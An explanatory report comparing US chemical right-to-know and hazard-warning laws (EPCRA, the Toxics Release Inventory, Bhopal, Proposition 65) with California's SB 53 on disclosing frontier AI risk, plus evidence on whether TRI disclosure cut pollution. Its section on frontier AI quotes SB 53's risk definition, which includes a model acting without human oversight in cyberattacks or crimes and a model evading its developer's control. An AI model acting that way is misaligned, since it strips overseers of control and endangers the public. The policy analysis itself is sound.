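# Right-to-know laws and hazard warnings as models for disclosing AI risk

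## What are right-to-know and hazard-warning laws, and why compare AI with them?

A right-to-know law entitles workers, neighbours or the public to information about a danger that a company creates. The United States adopted most of its well-known right-to-know laws in the 1980s to deal with toxic chemicals. Some require factories to report what they emit. Others require manufacturers to describe a chemical's dangers to the people who handle it, or businesses to warn their customers. These laws mostly let a company keep making, storing and releasing the same chemicals, as long as it tells people. *Right-to-know legislation* (Price, 2024) describes their purpose as helping the public avoid environmental hazards and protecting employees in dangerous industries.

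In September 2025 California applied the same idea to artificial intelligence, with a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit the risk of catastrophe from their most advanced models. The record of chemical disclosure, which covers about forty years, is the closest available evidence of how AI disclosure might work.

### How the laws arose

The right-to-know campaign began in factories and nearby neighbourhoods, several years before the disaster that people now associate with it. In 1979 residents of Bridesburg, an industrial neighbourhood of Philadelphia, formed a civic council to fight pollution they could neither see nor smell. The cancer death rate there was twice the national rate, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know*. That year the Law Center and PhilaPOSH, a local worker-safety group, brought unions, environmentalists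 and community organisations together in the Delaware Valley Toxics Coalition. The alliance made practical sense because, as Edith Jeffrey, a historian who took part in New Jersey's later campaign, points out, workers are best placed to know which practices endanger people inside and outside a plant, and environmentalists bring a larger constituency.

Philadelphia passed a right-to-know ordinance, drafted by the Public Interest Law Center, in January 1981 after negotiating with hostile business leaders. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Philadelphia Worker and Community Right-to-Know Act*, employers who used any of 450 substances had to label the containers and file data sheets with local agencies, which would show them to anyone who asked. The City Council reasoned that toxic substances in a workplace may end up in the air outside, so people who live or work in the city have a right to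 know what those substances are.

About 18 states and 30 localities followed, by the count in the Public Interest Law Center's *Right-to-Know Across the Nation*. New Jersey, then the second-largest chemical-producing state, went furthest. The State of New Jersey's *Worker and Community Right to Know Act* (1983) opens with the legislature's declaration that people have "an inherent right to know" about all the dangers around them. The legislature also argued on practical grounds that people who know a substance's name and the early symptoms it causes can often catch the harm in time, that fire and police departments need to know what a building contains, and that unfamiliar chemicals frighten people more than they should. The argument from rights and the practical arguments set different tests for the law, because giving people access to information fulfils their right to know but reduces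 harm only if somebody acts on the information.

The Bhopal disaster turned the right to know from a local cause into a national one. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in the Indian city of Bhopal owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Water had entered a storage tank and started a runaway reaction. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the plant had equipment to cool the tank, neutralise escaping gas and burn it off, but none of it was working. At least 3,800 people died immediately, most of them in the slum beside the plant. Estimates of premature deaths over the next two decades range from 15,000 to 20,000. Doctors in the overwhelmed hospitals did not know exactly which gas had escaped, and twenty years later, Broughton wrote, Union Carbide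 had still not disclosed precisely what was in the cloud. Local officials had known of safety problems at the plant but feared losing a large employer, and their knowledge was not enough to prevent the disaster.

Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. After Bhopal it stopped production there for five months, spent about $5 million on safety and said that a similar disaster could not happen at the plant. Coppock's *Communicating Corporate Disaster* reconstructs what happened next. On 11 August 1985, a reactor that the plant was using as a storage vessel expelled about 3,800 pounds of other chemicals. The shift supervisor did not know what had escaped and ran a computer simulation with methyl isocyanate as a stand-in, which predicted that the cloud would stay on the site. The cloud drifted into a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre. Hospitals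 treated 134 people and admitted 28, and nobody died. The plant's doctor told the hospitals that one of the chemicals, aldicarb oxime, was a very minor irritant, although the company had placed it in the most toxic of four categories in a memo to a congressional subcommittee the year before.

Coppock describes pressures that probably affect any company in such an emergency: lawyers advise saying as little as possible, communications staff advise saying everything immediately, and engineers want to wait until they are sure of the cause. The neighbours also had reasons to distrust the company. Most residents of Institute were Black, and Union Carbide had not hired Black workers until a few years earlier, so no plant employees lived in the town who could explain what went on inside. Union Carbide's chairman promised that in future the company would sound the alarm first and apologise afterwards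 if it proved unnecessary.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) became law on 17 October 1986. The Bhopal disaster led many in Congress to support it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)*. EPCRA was the first national community right-to-know law, five years after Philadelphia's local one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years (Text Version)* describes it as the first community right-to-know law, without limiting the claim to national laws.

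Much of the Act concerns planning for chemical emergencies, but its most famous part is the requirement that created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the public register of toxic releases. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes how a few senators and their advisers added a late requirement that manufacturers tell the public each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because a duty merely to report seemed weak beside pollution limits with strict penalties. Although a sudden catastrophe prompted the law, the releases in the TRI are mostly routine and lawful. The AI laws aim at rare and extreme events, so regulators who draw lessons from the TRI have to account for that difference.

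### Three models of disclosure

American chemical disclosure takes three main forms, which differ above all in who is supposed to read them.

The TRI is a public register of chemical quantities. Factories report each chemical at each site on a standard form, so anyone can compare a plant with others or with its own past. Residents can look up a nearby factory, but much of the register's influence comes through other readers. Beierle (2003), in *Environmental Information Disclosure*, describes how environmental groups, journalists, investors and peer firms press poor performers to improve. Graham and Miller see the TRI as a bridge between the older idea of information as a public right and the newer idea of information as a form of regulation.

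The Hazard Communication Standard, a federal workplace rule, requires manufacturers and employers to classify hazards, label containers, provide training and supply a safety data sheet, a 16-section technical document that accompanies a hazardous chemical. This information can help a warehouse worker deal with a leaking drum, which an annual total cannot. Under EPCRA, facilities must also send the sheets to emergency planners and the local fire department, as EPA's *What is EPCRA?* explains. These requirements are meant to help people handle chemicals safely when they already know they are near something dangerous and have some training in what to do.

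Proposition 65, a 1986 California law, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The warning is meant for people who may not know of the danger, and it may be a sentence on a package or a sign at an entrance. They have a few seconds to read it and usually only have to decide whether to go ahead.

A format that suits one of these readers can be of little use to another, such as tonnages for a shopper or a cancer warning for a firefighter.

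### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm. Exposure is contact between the hazard and someone it can hurt. Risk depends on both, and on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Disputes about warnings are often about which of these a warning should describe.

Methyl isocyanate reacts with moist tissue in the eyes and lungs. That hazard is the same when the chemical is sealed in a refrigerated tank, but exposure begins only when it escapes. At Bhopal, exposure fell roughly with distance from the plant. A model cited in *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* put concentrations above 25 parts per million in the worst-hit zones and below 1 in the mildly affected ones. In the early 1990s, a later owner of the Institute plant calculated what would happen if an underground tank lost its entire 253,600 pounds of the chemical. According to *Industrial Production and Use of MIC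 at Bayer CropScience*, concentrations would exceed the emergency guideline for life-threatening effects as far as 9 miles away, and the guideline for serious or irreversible effects as far as 28 miles away. Those distances describe how bad the accident could be, but to judge the risk, a neighbour would also need to know how probable it was, which depended on such things as double-walled tanks, leak detectors and operator training.

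The terms "hazard", "exposure" and "risk" also apply to AI models, though less neatly. If tests show that a model can give expert-level help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, that ability is the hazard. Exposure depends first on who can use the ability. A model that runs only on its developer's computers and refuses such requests gives people fewer opportunities to use it than one that anybody can download and modify. But the eventual victims may never have used the model themselves. Risk then depends on whether someone with the motive gets the help, whether the help makes the difference between failure and success, and how many people the weapon would kill. Further training can also change what a model can do, so the hazard may change after someone has described it, unlike the toxicity of a molecule.

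### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, treats them as a subset of foundation models. Developers train a foundation model on large amounts of data with a great deal of computing power, and it can then be used for many purposes, from writing software to scientific analysis. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers do not program each ability by hand, so they learn much of what a new model can do by testing it.

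California's law, Senate Bill 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

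The immediate deaths at Bhopal were 76 times that threshold. The accident at Institute, which put 28 people in hospital and killed nobody, would probably have fallen short of it.

### Why the comparison is worth making

Companies in both fields know more than the public about a danger that other people bear. Union Carbide had a toxicity classification for aldicarb oxime, while the families downwind had to rely on what the plant's doctor told them. An AI developer can see its own test results and unreleased models, but outsiders see what the developer chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives two examples from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the safety tests, although it had committed to the White House to report on significant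 new models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing.

Some of the people who run these companies also say in public that the danger could be catastrophic. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed disclosure rules for the largest developers as an interim step, while governments and industry work out safety standards and testing methods. Each of those developers would publish its plan for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Such statements make it hard for the industry to argue that the public has no right to ask about the danger, though they do not prove that the danger is real, and a company may give up little by supporting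 rules that match what it already does. California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

Both of New Jersey's arguments from 1983 have reappeared in the debate over AI disclosure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* treats knowing which goals and principles companies train AI systems to follow as a basic democratic right. It also argues on practical grounds that publishing them helps people notice problems and fix them quickly.

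Mary Graham, who co-wrote the TRI study, is more cautious. Graham's essay *Disclosure Dilemmas*, prompted by the safety commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023, calls transparency for a fast-moving technology with uncertain risks "uncharted territory". Graham argues that even simple disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer. The financial reporting laws of the 1930s at first set no standard format and left out railroads and banks. They improved because of continued pressure from investors, accountants and successive crises.

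Chemical hazards differ from catastrophic AI risk in how they can be measured, what harm they have already done and whom they threaten. Chemical releases can be measured by weight. Beierle reports that the first TRI data showed some 22,000 facilities producing about 6 billion pounds of reportable substances. Nobody has a comparable unit for catastrophic AI risk, and Bommasani and colleagues note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Chemical accidents have also left casualties to study, although the counts can be rough. The EPA gives 3,800 killed at Bhopal in one place and "more than 2000" killed or severely injured in another. No AI catastrophe on the scale that California's law describes has occurred, and experts disagree about how probable one is. Finally, a chemical plant threatens the people who live near it, and they can organise. At Institute, a college stood next to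 the site, the county had a siren, and a citizens' group could summon the company's president to a meeting. The people whom an AI-assisted attack might harm could live anywhere, and they have no similar way to summon a company's president.

Using chemical disclosure laws as a model for AI raises several questions. Did companies pollute less because they had to publish their chemical releases, or because of other pressures? Do workers and shoppers understand the information the law requires, and when do they stop paying attention to it? What could an AI developer report about an event that has never happened, in a form that an outsider could check? How much of that information would help an attacker? Which readers could act on it?

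## How does community right-to-know law work?

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) requires facilities to tell emergency planners and firefighters which hazardous chemicals they hold, to give immediate warning when a dangerous substance escapes, and to report their toxic releases each year for the public to see.

### Planning, accidents and inventories

The Act begins with emergency planning. *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know*, the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, requires each governor to appoint a state emergency response commission. The commission then appoints a local emergency planning committee for each district. The committee must include representatives of elected officials, police, firefighters, hospital staff, journalists, community groups and the facilities' owners. It writes an emergency plan and reviews it every year. It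 must identify the dangerous sites and the transport routes, work out how to detect a release and whom it would reach, and arrange evacuation routes, training and drills.

A facility comes under these planning rules when it holds more than a set amount of a substance on EPA's list of extremely hazardous substances. It then has 60 days to tell the state commission and the local committee that it is covered. The facility must also appoint someone to take part in the planning, and must give the committee any information needed for the plan. Congress gave EPA 30 days to set the threshold amounts. If the agency missed that deadline, the threshold would be 2 pounds, which would have covered almost every user.

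After an accidental release above a set quantity, the owner must immediately notify the local committee's emergency coordinator and the state commission by telephone, by radio or in person. This duty does not apply if the release exposes only people on the site. The owner must give the chemical's name, the estimated quantity, the time and duration, the health risks and the precautions to take, as far as these are known at the time. The owner must call without delay even when it is unclear what has escaped, as it was at Institute in 1985, and must send a written update as soon as practicable. The local plan must explain how officials will alert the public after they are notified.

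Chemical inventories help emergency responders prepare. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency and hazardous chemical inventory forms*, facilities that must keep safety data sheets under the workplace rules must send those sheets, along with a yearly inventory form, to the state commission, the local committee and the fire department. For most chemicals, EPA's regulations require this only if the site holds at least 10,000 pounds at one time, but the threshold for extremely hazardous substances is 500 pounds or less. The fire department can also inspect the site and find out exactly where the chemicals are. Residents who know the inventory exists can request it from the commission or the committee.

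### The Toxics Release Inventory

Section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which anyone can consult without making a request. A facility must report to the TRI if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical in a calendar year. For most chemicals, EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025) puts the threshold at 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds "otherwise used", for example as a cleaning solvent. Processing includes mixing a chemical into a product for sale.

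Chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in the body have much lower thresholds, 10 or 100 pounds for most and 0.1 gram for dioxins. The threshold is 100 pounds for the listed PFAS, which belong to a large family of synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly.

All of these thresholds are based on how much of a chemical a plant handles. A plant that processes a million pounds of a chemical and releases almost none has to report, while one that uses 9,000 pounds of solvent and lets it all evaporate does not.

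The original law covered only manufacturers. EPA has since added metal mines, power plants that burn coal or oil, hazardous waste sites and some other industries. According to EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*, a November 2021 rule added natural gas processing plants, and in the first year 305 of them reported 115 million pounds of listed chemicals in their waste. EPA can also extend reporting to individual facilities, as it did in December 2021 for 29 that use ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas.

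The U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* requires a facility to file a form for each chemical stating how it uses the chemical, the largest amount on site during the year (as a range), how it treats its waste and how well the treatment works, and how much of the chemical entered the air, water and land. Since the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, facilities have also had to report recycling and efforts to create less waste. Some can use a shorter form certifying only that the amount in their releases and waste stayed below a limit. A facility may withhold a chemical's specific identity if it can justify a trade-secret claim.

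EPA's *TRI-Listed Chemicals* listed 799 individual chemicals and 33 categories in March 2026. EPA can add a chemical on any of three grounds: serious short-term harm to people beyond the site boundary from continuous or frequently recurring releases; cancer, birth defects or other serious chronic effects; and significant environmental damage. The first ground excludes a chemical whose only danger to neighbours is a rare accident, a danger that EPCRA handles mainly through emergency planning. The second depends only on the hazard, so EPA can list a carcinogen without estimating how many people breathe it.

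EPA can remove a chemical from the list if there is not enough evidence for any of the three grounds. It removed acetone, a common solvent, and facilities last reported it for 1993. Anyone may petition for a change on either of the health grounds, and EPA has 180 days to start making a rule or publish its reasons for refusing. If a state governor asks for an addition and EPA does neither in that time, the chemical is added automatically.

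Facilities send EPA and the state their reports for the previous calendar year by 1 July. EPA puts the data online and publishes a national analysis, with a mapping tool that lets people look up their own area. The analysis for 2022 covered more than 21,000 facilities (EPA, 2024). They reported on 522 of the 827 chemicals and categories then listed. No covered facility handled enough of the other 305 to trigger a report.

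The register gives amounts in pounds, without adjusting for how toxic a chemical is or how many people are exposed to it. EPA warns that a small amount of one listed chemical may be more dangerous than a large amount of another, and that living near a reporting facility is not necessarily unsafe.

### One factory's reports

Suppose a paint factory has eight full-time employees and five part-timers who each work 1,000 hours a year. A full-time job counts as 2,000 hours, according to J. J. Keller's compliance guide *Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) reporting*. The factory's 21,000 hours therefore equal 10.5 full-time employees, just enough for the TRI to cover it. In 2026 it handles five chemicals, including the PFAS sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate (PFHxS-Na).

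| Chemical | Handled during 2026 | Most on site at once | What the factory must file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | 40,000 lb mixed into paint | 12,000 lb | TRI report, data sheet, inventory form |
| Xylene | 18,000 lb mixed into paint | 4,000 lb | No routine report |
| Acetone | 30,000 lb used for cleaning | 11,000 lb | Data sheet, inventory form |
| PFHxS-Na | 120 lb mixed into paint | 40 lb | TRI report |
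| Chlorine | 1,800 lb used to treat water | 300 lb | Planning notice, data sheet, inventory form |

Chlorine is an extremely hazardous substance with a planning threshold of 100 pounds, so the factory must notify the state commission and the local committee within 60 days of first exceeding that amount. It must send data sheets for toluene, acetone and chlorine to the commission, the committee and the fire department within three months of each chemical passing its inventory threshold. It must send the inventory form to the same three bodies by 1 March 2027, and the TRI reports on toluene and PFHxS-Na to EPA and the state by 1 July 2027.

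The xylene appears in neither the inventory nor the TRI. If the factory used the same 18,000 pounds to wash its tanks, it would exceed the 10,000-pound threshold for "otherwise used" chemicals and have to file a TRI report.

Now suppose that 20 pounds of chlorine leak and drift over the fence. This exceeds the 10-pound threshold for an accident notice, so the factory must call the local coordinator and the state commission immediately and follow up in writing. The leak will not appear in the TRI, because the factory uses too little chlorine in a year to report it there. A neighbour who checked only the TRI would find the toluene and the PFAS but not the chlorine, which is the chemical most likely to force an evacuation.

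### Estimates and verification

Section 313 does not require the factory to take new measurements of how much toluene escapes. The company can use readily available data, including measurements that other laws already require, or make "reasonable estimates" if it has none. EPA accepts several methods of estimation. A company can multiply the amount it handles by a published emission factor, which is a typical rate of loss for that kind of process. It can calculate a mass balance by subtracting the amount that left in products and waste from the amount that came in. It can also rely on engineering judgement.

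These methods can give different answers. Say the paint factory bought 40,000 pounds of toluene, shipped 38,800 pounds in paint and sent 500 pounds away as waste. By mass balance, 700 pounds evaporated. But if the figure for the paint is wrong by just 1 per cent, the true release could be from 312 to 1,088 pounds. An emission factor of 2 per cent would give 800 pounds. If the factory switched methods from one year to the next, its reported emissions would change even if nothing at the plant had.

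The statute requires a senior official to certify the report's "accuracy and completeness", but the regulation's wording, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release reporting form and instructions*, is weaker. The official certifies, to the best of their knowledge, that the amounts are accurate "based upon reasonable estimates using data available to the preparer", so they can honestly sign a figure that is badly wrong.

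Outsiders have few ways to find an error in a plant's reported releases. EPA reviews data quality and investigates violations, but the law does not require anyone to measure the releases independently before the figures go online. Residents do not share the fire department's right to inspect a site. Congress knew of the problem in 1986, when it ordered a National Academy of Sciences study of whether mass-balance data could help determine how accurate reported releases were.

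The estimation rule makes reporting cheaper, and it probably made the register easier to start, since thousands of plants could report without first installing instruments. But the public may know least about the plants that take the fewest measurements. An AI law that required developers to report only the test results they already had would have the same problem, because a developer that had run few tests would have little to disclose.

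### Penalties and citizen suits

EPCRA as passed in 1986 allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 for failing to file an inventory form or a TRI report, and counted each further day as a separate violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum. Knowingly and wilfully failing to report an accidental release is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison for a first conviction.

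Private citizens can enforce parts of the Act too. Any person may sue a company that has not filed its data sheets, inventory forms, TRI reports or written accident updates. They must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and EPA, and the suit cannot go ahead if EPA is diligently pursuing the case. People may also sue EPA, for instance if it misses the deadline for answering a petition about the chemical list.

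The Supreme Court made citizen suits much less threatening in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). An environmental group had notified a Chicago manufacturer that its reports were years overdue, and the company filed them all before the group could sue. The Court held that the group had no standing because the violations were over and any penalty would go to the US Treasury, which wouldn't help the group. A company that has ignored the law for years can usually avoid a citizen suit by filing its reports during the notice period, although EPA can still fine it.

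### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent changes to the TRI concern PFAS. In 2019 Congress required that a PFAS be added to the list automatically in the January after certain EPA decisions about it, such as completing a toxicity assessment. Nine were added for 2025, and PFHxS-Na was added for 2026, bringing the number of listed PFAS to 206, according to a February press release from EPA (2026). EPA's *Implementing Statutory Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2026) explains that the agency took no public comments on the rule because it had "no discretion as to the outcome".

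Two broader proposals do depend on EPA's decisions. The October 2024 proposal would add 16 more PFAS and 15 PFAS categories to the list. The January 2025 proposal would clarify that suppliers must tell customers about a PFAS in their products as soon as it is added. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes PFAS Rulemakings* reports that the government's regulatory agenda scheduled final versions of both for July 2026.

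EPA has also revised the forms. Starting with reports covering 2025, facilities must list releases unrelated to normal production, such as those from accidents, separately for air, water and land. A rule that took effect on 21 August 2026 replaces EPA's hazard categories for the separate chemical inventories with those of the Hazard Communication Standard. Sidley's *EPA + OSHA* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says facilities must use the new categories from January 2028. Firefighters should then find the same hazard descriptions on the inventory form and the safety data sheet.

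In May 2026, three months after adding PFHxS-Na to the TRI, EPA proposed to withdraw its decision to regulate a closely related chemical, PFHxS, in drinking water. The 2019 law made the reporting duty automatic, but the drinking-water rule depended on a decision that EPA could try to reverse.

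## Did the Toxics Release Inventory make companies pollute less?

The toxic releases that US companies reported to the TRI fell by 43 per cent between 1988 and 1999, according to the economists Bui and Mayer in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*. Most of the fall came early. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, gives a drop of more than 45 per cent by 1994. The totals vary between counts because companies revise old reports and EPA changes the list of chemicals. EPA firmly credited the TRI for the fall, and in 2002 called it a "tremendously successful program". The political scientists Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan quote this in EPA's workshop volume *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004).

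The fall in releases is by itself weak evidence that disclosure caused it. Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so we can't compare the trends before and after the law. If releases had already been falling by 5 per cent a year, that trend alone would have cut them by about a quarter between 1988 and 1994. The law also applied to all manufacturers above the thresholds at the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

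Other pressures to cut pollution grew in the same years. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Under a voluntary EPA programme called 33/50, companies promised to cut their releases of certain chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. By 2004 about 35 states had right-to-know laws that went further than the federal one, and several set targets for reducing releases.

The national total also hides wide variation between plants. Kraft and his co-authors found that between 1991 and 1997, 134 plants in the average state reduced their releases and 100 increased them. In 1999, 50 of the 21,000 reporting facilities accounted for 31 per cent of all releases, so a few decisions at very large sites could change the national total.

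### How much of the fall was real?

Because of the reporting thresholds, a plant can disappear from the record while it is still polluting. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent one year and 24,000 pounds the next, and 5 per cent escapes each time. Its releases fall only from 1,300 pounds to 1,200, but it doesn't have to report the second year's releases because it processed less than the 25,000-pound threshold.

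| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent processed | 26,000 lb | 24,000 lb |
| Solvent that escapes | 1,300 lb | 1,200 lb |
| Release in the TRI | 1,300 lb | No report |

The plant has cut its releases by 100 pounds, or about 8 per cent, but anyone who adds up the reports will count a cut of 1,300 pounds. If nine other plants each kept releasing 1,300 pounds, the total for the ten would appear to fall by 10 per cent but would actually have fallen by less than 1 per cent.

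Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40 per cent of the fall in Massachusetts's reported releases may have come from plants that no longer had to report. Massachusetts is a good place to study this because plants there must report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state's form also has an optional question for plants that have stopped reporting a chemical.

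Bennear's earlier version of the study, published under the name Lori Snyder in the EPA volume, describes the reasons plants gave for no longer reporting a chemical. Between 1990 and 1999, plants reported a chemical one year and not the next in 3,758 cases. They explained 1,271 of these. In 844 of the explained cases, about two-thirds, plants were still using the chemical but in amounts below the threshold. Plants had eliminated the chemical without a substitute in only 60. Plants that had been close to the threshold were more likely to drop below it. Some managers may have intended this, but a plant just above the threshold can also fall below it because of an ordinary dip in business.

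Snyder used these answers to predict the reasons in the unexplained cases, then calculated how much pollution might be missing. The 40 per cent figure is the worst case, which assumes that every plant that fell below the threshold kept releasing as much as in its last report, indefinitely. If those releases had all stopped, there would be no error. The national figure could be higher or lower, because most Massachusetts plants face a single threshold of 10,000 pounds for all uses of a chemical combined.

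Thresholds also distort comparisons between plants. When Bennear divided facilities into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45 per cent of them could be in the wrong group. Environmental groups and journalists use such rankings to decide which companies to criticise.

A rule change can also make pollution appear to rise when it hasn't. After EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead, the number of lead reports in Texas rose sixfold between 2001 and 2002, according to *Entry and Exit Patterns of “Toxic” Firms* (De Silva, Hubbard and Schiller, 2016). Many plants that had been using lead all along now had to report it.

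Some of the national fall was real, however, and the best evidence comes from oil refineries. Bui linked their TRI reports to confidential Census records of what each refinery bought and produced. Refineries cannot easily replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, because crude oil makes up more than 90 per cent of their inputs. Between 1988 and 1995 their toxic air emissions fell by about 40 per cent, even though the industry's output grew and it made more of the products associated with higher releases. Their toxic releases to water rose by 54 per cent, but this was an increase of less than 3 million pounds, compared with a cut of about 42 million pounds in air emissions.

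### Investors

In much of the early research, researchers looked for an explanation in the stock market. EPA published the first TRI data on 19 June 1989. In an event study, researchers compare a company's share price around such a date with the price they would expect from the whole market's movement. They call the difference an abnormal return.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the register lost value when the data came out, by about $4.1 million on average according to De Silva and colleagues. Konar and Cohen (1997) also found significant losses, and offered evidence that these gave companies a reason to cut their emissions. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) followed chemical companies through several years of announcements. According to Bui, they found that companies that lost value later released less on their own sites and sent more waste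 elsewhere. Companies that gained value also sent more waste elsewhere, which makes it harder to credit the change to punishment by investors.

Bui found a flaw in the share-price studies. Event studies usually assume that chance movements in different companies' shares are independent, so they tend to cancel out in the average. But every company in the TRI has the same announcement date, so if other news affects an industry that day, its companies' shares move together and shift the average. In 1990 the announcement fell on the day that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, announced a price increase, and the oil companies' abnormal returns were positive.

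The error can be large even when shares move together only slightly. For N equally volatile companies whose abnormal returns have an average correlation of ρ, the correct standard error is √(1 + (N − 1)ρ) times the one that assumes independence. On the first announcement day, the roughly 50 oil companies in Bui's sample that reported to the TRI had an average abnormal return of −0.7 per cent, with a standard error of 0.3 per cent by the usual method, which looks statistically significant. If the average correlation between their returns were just 0.1, a figure chosen here for illustration, the standard error would be about 0.73 per cent, and chance could easily explain the fall.

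Bui treated all the reporting oil companies as a single portfolio and looked at 50 days around the announcements. The portfolio's return differed significantly from the expected return on four of those days, higher on two and lower on two. Chance alone would produce two or three such days. Companies that reported an increase in releases did no worse than those that reported a decrease.

Bui corrected the results only for oil companies, so the losses in other industries may have been real. But share prices cannot be the whole explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after EPA expanded the list of chemicals, and found that those owned by private firms, which have no publicly traded shares for bad news to depress, improved faster.

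Investors may have more influence when they make specific demands. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2021), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, found that companies cut their toxic releases after environmental activist investors targeted them. The companies spent more on equipment to reduce pollution, and the air within a mile of their plants improved. This is stronger evidence that shareholders can change a company's behaviour than that the register can, because investors had to choose the targets and keep up the pressure.

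### Neighbours

Bui and Mayer found that the first TRI data had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, although houses near the dirtiest plants should have lost value if the register had given residents alarming news. They used price indexes for each zip code, based on repeated sales of the same homes. Later cuts in reported releases had no significant effect on prices either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than half a per cent even where the cuts were large. Prices also showed no effect in areas where many people read newspapers. Releases did not fall faster in places whose residents seemed better able to organise.

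A zip code may be too large an area for this test. *Toxic Assets* (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, 2024) examined individual house sales across the country, and used a rule change that made it easier to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the pollution. Coal and oil power plants, mines and several other industries first had to report their releases for 1998. When EPA published those figures in 2000, the reported national total nearly tripled, to 7.3 billion pounds, although these industries had been polluting all along. News coverage of the data lowered house prices, but only within half a mile of facilities that reported more than 100 tons.

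The size of the effect on house prices is uncertain. In a 2018 draft, Moulton and colleagues compared sales in the 26 weeks before and after publication. Prices within half a mile of the largest polluters fell by about 4.5 per cent, an estimate based on only about 3,300 homes. They fell by about 8 per cent relative to prices of homes more than five miles away. But prices of the distant homes rose by about 4 per cent, which the researchers could not explain, and that rise may account for much of the gap between the two estimates.

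Even a clear fall in house prices would not by itself make a factory pollute less. Bui and Mayer observe that the owner might benefit, since land for expansion would be cheaper. Residents have to put pressure on the company, which takes time and money that each would rather someone else spent.

There is some evidence that organised pressure works. Kraft and his co-authors found that the number of people in conservation groups was the best predictor of a state's ratio of plants cutting releases to plants increasing them. They also cite a survey in which more than half of corporate leaders acknowledged that community activists had influenced their companies. The state comparison is only a correlation, though, and states with many conservationists may differ in other ways that the analysis missed.

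### Newspapers

Few residents are likely to search a government database, but many might read a local article that lists the area's worst polluters. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) opens with two Chevron refineries that each reported emissions of around a million pounds in 2003. The one in Contra Costa County, California, had several newspapers nearby, which published five articles about it within two days of the release of that year's TRI data. By 2009 its emissions had fallen by half. The other, in Jackson County, Mississippi, had one newspaper within 20 miles and received no coverage from 2003 to 2008. Its emissions fell by 7 per cent.

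Campa compared thousands of plants in the same industry group, county and year, because comparing two refineries in different states would prove nothing. Campa counted the newspapers near each plant, giving closer papers more weight. Emissions were 15 per cent lower at plants with almost the highest density of newspapers than at those with almost the lowest. The relationship was strongest in industries that sell to consumers, who can buy elsewhere.

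The same calculations suggest that the national effect is small. Campa estimates that total emissions would be only 3 per cent higher if no plant had a newspaper nearby, though emissions from plants making consumer goods would be 11 per cent higher. Campa found local coverage of only 4 per cent of the 20 largest polluters in each state, according to Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*. If newspapers do reduce pollution, it must be partly because managers fear coverage, since most plants never receive any.

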